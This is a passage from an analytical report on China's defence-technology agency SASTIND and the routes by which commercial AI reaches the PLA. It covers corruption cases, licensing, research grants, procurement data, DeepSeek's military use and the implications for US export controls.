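The Party's control over SASTIND's officials is easier to see than its control over the policy. On 5 August 2026 a court in Sichuan sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the agency, to ten years in prison and a fine of 3.8 million yuan. Xinhua's *Former deputy head of China's defense technology agency sentenced to 10 years in jail* (2026) reports that Zhang accepted more than 43.38 million yuan between 2008 and 2025 for helping others with "administrative approvals", investment deals and other matters. After retiring, Zhang took another 11.7 million for using old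 connections to help people win business and project contracts. The court gave a lenient sentence partly because Zhang had surrendered, confessed and returned the money.

SASTIND issues many kinds of approval, and Xinhua does not specify which were involved, so the case is not evidence of bribery over production licences.

In a second case, the Party's discipline commission announced on 24 June 2026 that it was investigating Bian Zhigang, a deputy head of SASTIND since February 2024 and also deputy director of the space administration. Albee Zhang (2026), in *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown*, reports that Bian had spent most of their career at SASTIND and that official websites removed Bian's profile after the announcement. The commission used its standard phrase for corruption and bribery. Zhang does not link the investigation to licensing.

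## Does SASTIND help commercial AI reach the Chinese military?

SASTIND helps commercial AI reach the Chinese military, but only a little. It pays for some military AI research and has recommended civilian technology to military buyers. However, most of the commercial AI known to have reached the PLA came through contracts that military units signed themselves, and some came from models that anyone can download.

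### The routes into the PLA

Commercial AI can reach the PLA in at least six ways.

| Route | Who decides | SASTIND's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside a licensed weapon, such as target recognition in a missile | The army orders the weapon, and its maker usually picks the software | Licenses the weapon's maker, together with the army |
| Subcontract from a state arms group | The arms group | Shares information about possible suppliers |
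| SASTIND research grant | SASTIND | Sets the topics, picks the winners and pays |
| Official matchmaking | Military and arms-industry buyers | Compiles a directory with MIIT |
| Direct purchase by the PLA | The military buyer | None, unless the product needs a licence |
| Free use of an openly released model | The user | None |

These routes often overlap. An engineer at an arms group can download a free model, adapt it with a subcontractor's help and build it into a drone that needs a licence.

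SASTIND has the most power over complete weapons. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, report that the private company Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. They call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. The catalogue very likely still includes combat drones, so SASTIND and the army would have had to approve Tengden as a producer. Although Tengden is private, it has ties to the state. Its founder helped design the J-10 fighter at a state aircraft institute, and two provincial-level governments have invested in the company.

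### Does AI software need a production licence?

Companies can probably sell much commercial AI to the military without a SASTIND licence. The 2018 cuts took most devices and components off the licence catalogue, and even the longer 2015 version had no class specifically for software. Wei lists the 2015 classes, which covered missiles, aircraft, ships, military electronic systems and the like. A company that sells a translation program to an army unit is therefore unlikely to need SASTIND's permission.

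This inference is hard to check because the full text of the 2018 catalogue does not appear to be public, so outsiders rely on official announcements and brokers' summaries. It also likely has exceptions. Officials removed only "ordinary" military electronics, which implies that some more important systems stayed in the catalogue, and AI that runs a command network or an electronic-warfare system could fall under one of those entries.

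For most other software, secrecy rules and military buyers' requirements probably matter more than SASTIND's licence. A developer may need classified radar images to train a target-recognition model, and it generally cannot see them without the secrecy qualification. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that many of the PLA's AI requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years. This rule shuts new AI companies out of those contracts even if the licensing catalogue is shortened.

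### What SASTIND pays for

SASTIND contributes to military AI most directly by funding research. The first of six themes in its June 2018 call for frontier research was intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control. SASTIND wanted to bring machine learning, big data and smart sensors into the defence industry. The topics included automated reasoning and decision-making in a simulated battlefield, recognising and tracking targets in complex scenes, shared human-machine control, and finding security flaws in firmware, the software built into hardware.

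Projects normally lasted two to three years. SASTIND offered 3 to 5 million yuan for work that would produce a prototype, software or a technical standard, and 1 to 3 million for exploratory research, including battlefield reasoning and target tracking. Universities could get another 0.5 to 1 million for approved defence disciplines. These sums are modest, as are the army's AI contracts. In McFaul and colleagues' data, the average contract for a nontraditional vendor was worth about $170,000, or roughly 1.2 million yuan.

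Private companies could apply through their provincial defence-industry office, but the conditions favoured established institutions. A private company leading a project had to include a defence-industry organisation as a partner and potential user. The lead researcher needed a senior professional title, which is common in universities and state institutes but probably rarer in young software companies. The public call gave only the names of the main tasks, so private applicants had to ask officials for the technical targets.

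The partner rule could help a newcomer find its first military customer. It could also give an arms group an early look at a potential competitor's technology.

SASTIND's timetable is poorly suited to AI. A project from the 2018 call would have finished around 2021, before today's large language models existed. No comparable AI call from recent years appears to be public, so it is unclear how much SASTIND now spends on AI.

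### How the 2018 directory worked

In May 2018 MIIT and SASTIND asked for civilian technologies to recommend to the army and the defence industry. Their notice named 13 fields, including target recognition, data and image processing, big data and cloud computing, intelligent unmanned equipment, and simulation. Civilian companies, research institutes and universities could submit products if they owned the intellectual property.

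Provincial industry and defence offices collected the entries, did a first review and wrote recommendations. They were supposed to send no more than 40 entries per field, or about 520 across the named fields. Entries could not contain state secrets, and each submission needed a written secrecy review. The education ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national business federation and some high-tech zones could also nominate products after similar checks. MIIT's fusion department and SASTIND's planning department then organised a review and chose what to include.

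Hebei province's defence-industry office passed the notice on at the end of May and gave applicants only until 29 June to deliver paper forms and a disc. It also planned to publish its own directory of dual-use technology later that year.

A listing may have helped an unknown company get noticed, especially one far from Beijing. But it did not come with an order, and there seems to be no public count of the contracts that followed. The secrecy rule also made listings less useful, because a company could describe its image-recognition software in general terms but not say how well it identified a particular warship.

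SASTIND still runs schemes to move technology between the military and civilian sectors, though not necessarily towards the military. In 2025, Shenzhen's defence-industry office invited companies to apply for rewards under SASTIND's "treasure hunt" plan (深圳市国防科工办, *关于开展2025年军工技术推广专项奖励性后补助项目申报的通知*, 2025). Applicants needed average annual sales of at least 20 million yuan from the new product and a profit margin of 10 percent. The subsidy's name refers to spreading defence-industry technology, so it may mainly reward companies that turn military inventions into civilian goods.

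### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The notices named 1,560 winners. The study focuses on the 338 winners with at least two awards, and credits a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where the link is known.

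Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were nontraditional vendors. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions. But eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state firms or defence-linked research institutions. The largest state supplier, CETC, won 90 contracts, and the state firms also won much larger contracts.

| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
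|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

By value, then, nontraditional vendors received about a quarter of the money disclosed for these suppliers, and state firms more than 60 percent.

The data have large gaps. They exclude classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices give no price. The definition of AI is broad enough to include drones, virtual reality and some data processing. Ownership is also hard to establish, because the study relies on what companies report about themselves. The top nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares. But iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group.

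McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern. Their data start in 2023, so they cannot show whether private suppliers did worse before the catalogue cuts. Seventy-three of the vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion and SASTIND was shortening the catalogue, but China's civilian technology sector was also growing quickly then, so the founding dates do not establish the cause either.

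SASTIND may have had more influence on universities. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities under SASTIND's parent ministry, won 114 contracts. One of the seven, Beijing Institute of Technology, coaches its researchers on applying for SASTIND grants and was among the top fifteen suppliers. SASTIND's money may have helped build expertise that the army later bought, although that expertise was in defence universities rather than commercial companies.

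### What the army asks for

Requests for proposals show what the PLA wanted to buy. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to track objects underwater with sonar, predict social unrest from news and social media, or make and detect deepfakes. The PLA is especially interested in software that supports decisions, partly because it doubts its officers' judgement.

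Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many required results within three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were experiments, and they cannot tell whether the resulting products worked or units adopted them.

The PLA's requests were surprisingly detailed, even on sensitive subjects such as space and cyber operations, probably because it wanted to attract commercial companies that had never worked with it. In effect, the PLA now finds commercial suppliers itself, on a much larger scale than SASTIND's directory seems to have allowed.

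### One supplier's contracts and ban

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that releases models for others to download and adapt. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period that specified tools based on its models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Their analysis, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, was written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Reuters reviewed some of the same material but could not verify every tender, according to its report *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, carried by NDTV.

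One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in a coal-mining region of north China. It can work on classified projects and builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors and AI chips. Cheung and Lau found that it had defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, with customers including the PLA and the state space group CASC. These contracts were all for AI hardware, so 100 Trust seems to have been selling the PLA machines to run AI, more than new AI of its own.

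On 8 February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military procurement, across every service, for one year. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun 2026), an article in The Diplomat, reports that the company had submitted falsified bidding materials.

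Sun takes the ban as evidence that the army wants more AI than competent suppliers can provide. That is plausible, but Sun does not specify what the company falsified, and a supplier can lie about its past contracts and still deliver working servers. Sun also calls such violations common in PLA procurement, so one case is weak evidence about AI in particular.

SASTIND does not appear in either account. Secrecy clearance made 100 Trust eligible for classified work, military buyers gave it contracts, and a military procurement office punished it. If its products were ordinary servers, it probably never needed a production licence.

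Some users can adopt DeepSeek's AI without a contract with the company or permission from SASTIND. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, filed a patent that uses DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). A senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters has said that his team uses DeepSeek in aircraft research.

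### Is fusion working?

State firms won most of the disclosed money in the Georgetown figures, so Sun's view that private companies are doing "most of the delivering" in military AI is stronger than those figures support. It fits the DeepSeek contracts better, because private companies can adapt a free model faster than a large conglomerate can.

McFaul and colleagues write more cautiously that Beijing's efforts "may be yielding results". Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, compared with 63 percent for state firms. This suggests real competition, although the notices list at most three bidders, so they omit many losing bidders. The study also finds that private companies still face high barriers and that state arms groups remain protected, especially in major weapons.

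Buying AI also does not ensure that the military can use it well. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Chinese military researchers have complained of small test samples, unpredictable delays and one model that chose targets too aggressively.

On this evidence, fusion works best for software, small drones and other products that the army can buy cheaply and try out quickly. It has had much less effect on who builds major weapons. It also contributes little to the use of open models, since any army can download them without a fusion policy.

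### What this means for foreign controls

Sanctions on the state arms groups miss many of the PLA's AI suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. Adding them to the Entity List, the US export blacklist, might not help for long. Sun points out that the owner of a small company can close it and register the same team under another name.

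Larger companies are easier to identify. In June 2026 the US Defense Department named Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as companies that support the PLA, Asia Times reported. The designation restricts their access to US defence contracts, but it cannot stop a Chinese military unit from downloading one of Alibaba's open models.

McFaul and Bresnick argue in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* for controlling chips instead. The PLA uses commercial models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, so limiting China's access to those chips could slow military AI no matter which supplier wins the contract. The PLA also wants the chips for itself. In May 2025, one of its laboratories asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. Another unit wanted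 to rent time on Nvidia chips through a supplier's computing cluster.

Sun warns that chip controls also push private companies towards Huawei hardware and make them more dependent on the state, which gives them more reason to seek military work. This drawback does not cancel out the benefit if the controls lead Chinese companies to train weaker models. Chip controls do not restrict access to models that are already public.

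Universities are even harder to screen. East China Normal University won five of the PLA's AI contracts even though an Australian tracker of defence links rated it "low risk". McFaul and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities because they could end useful research and weaken American science.

A SASTIND licence or grant is a good warning sign for a foreign company or university checking a Chinese partner, but its absence means little because an AI supplier may never deal with SASTIND. PLA award notices, army supplier registration and secrecy clearance are more useful to check, but the public record is shrinking. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and Beijing has restricted overseas access to company registration databases.
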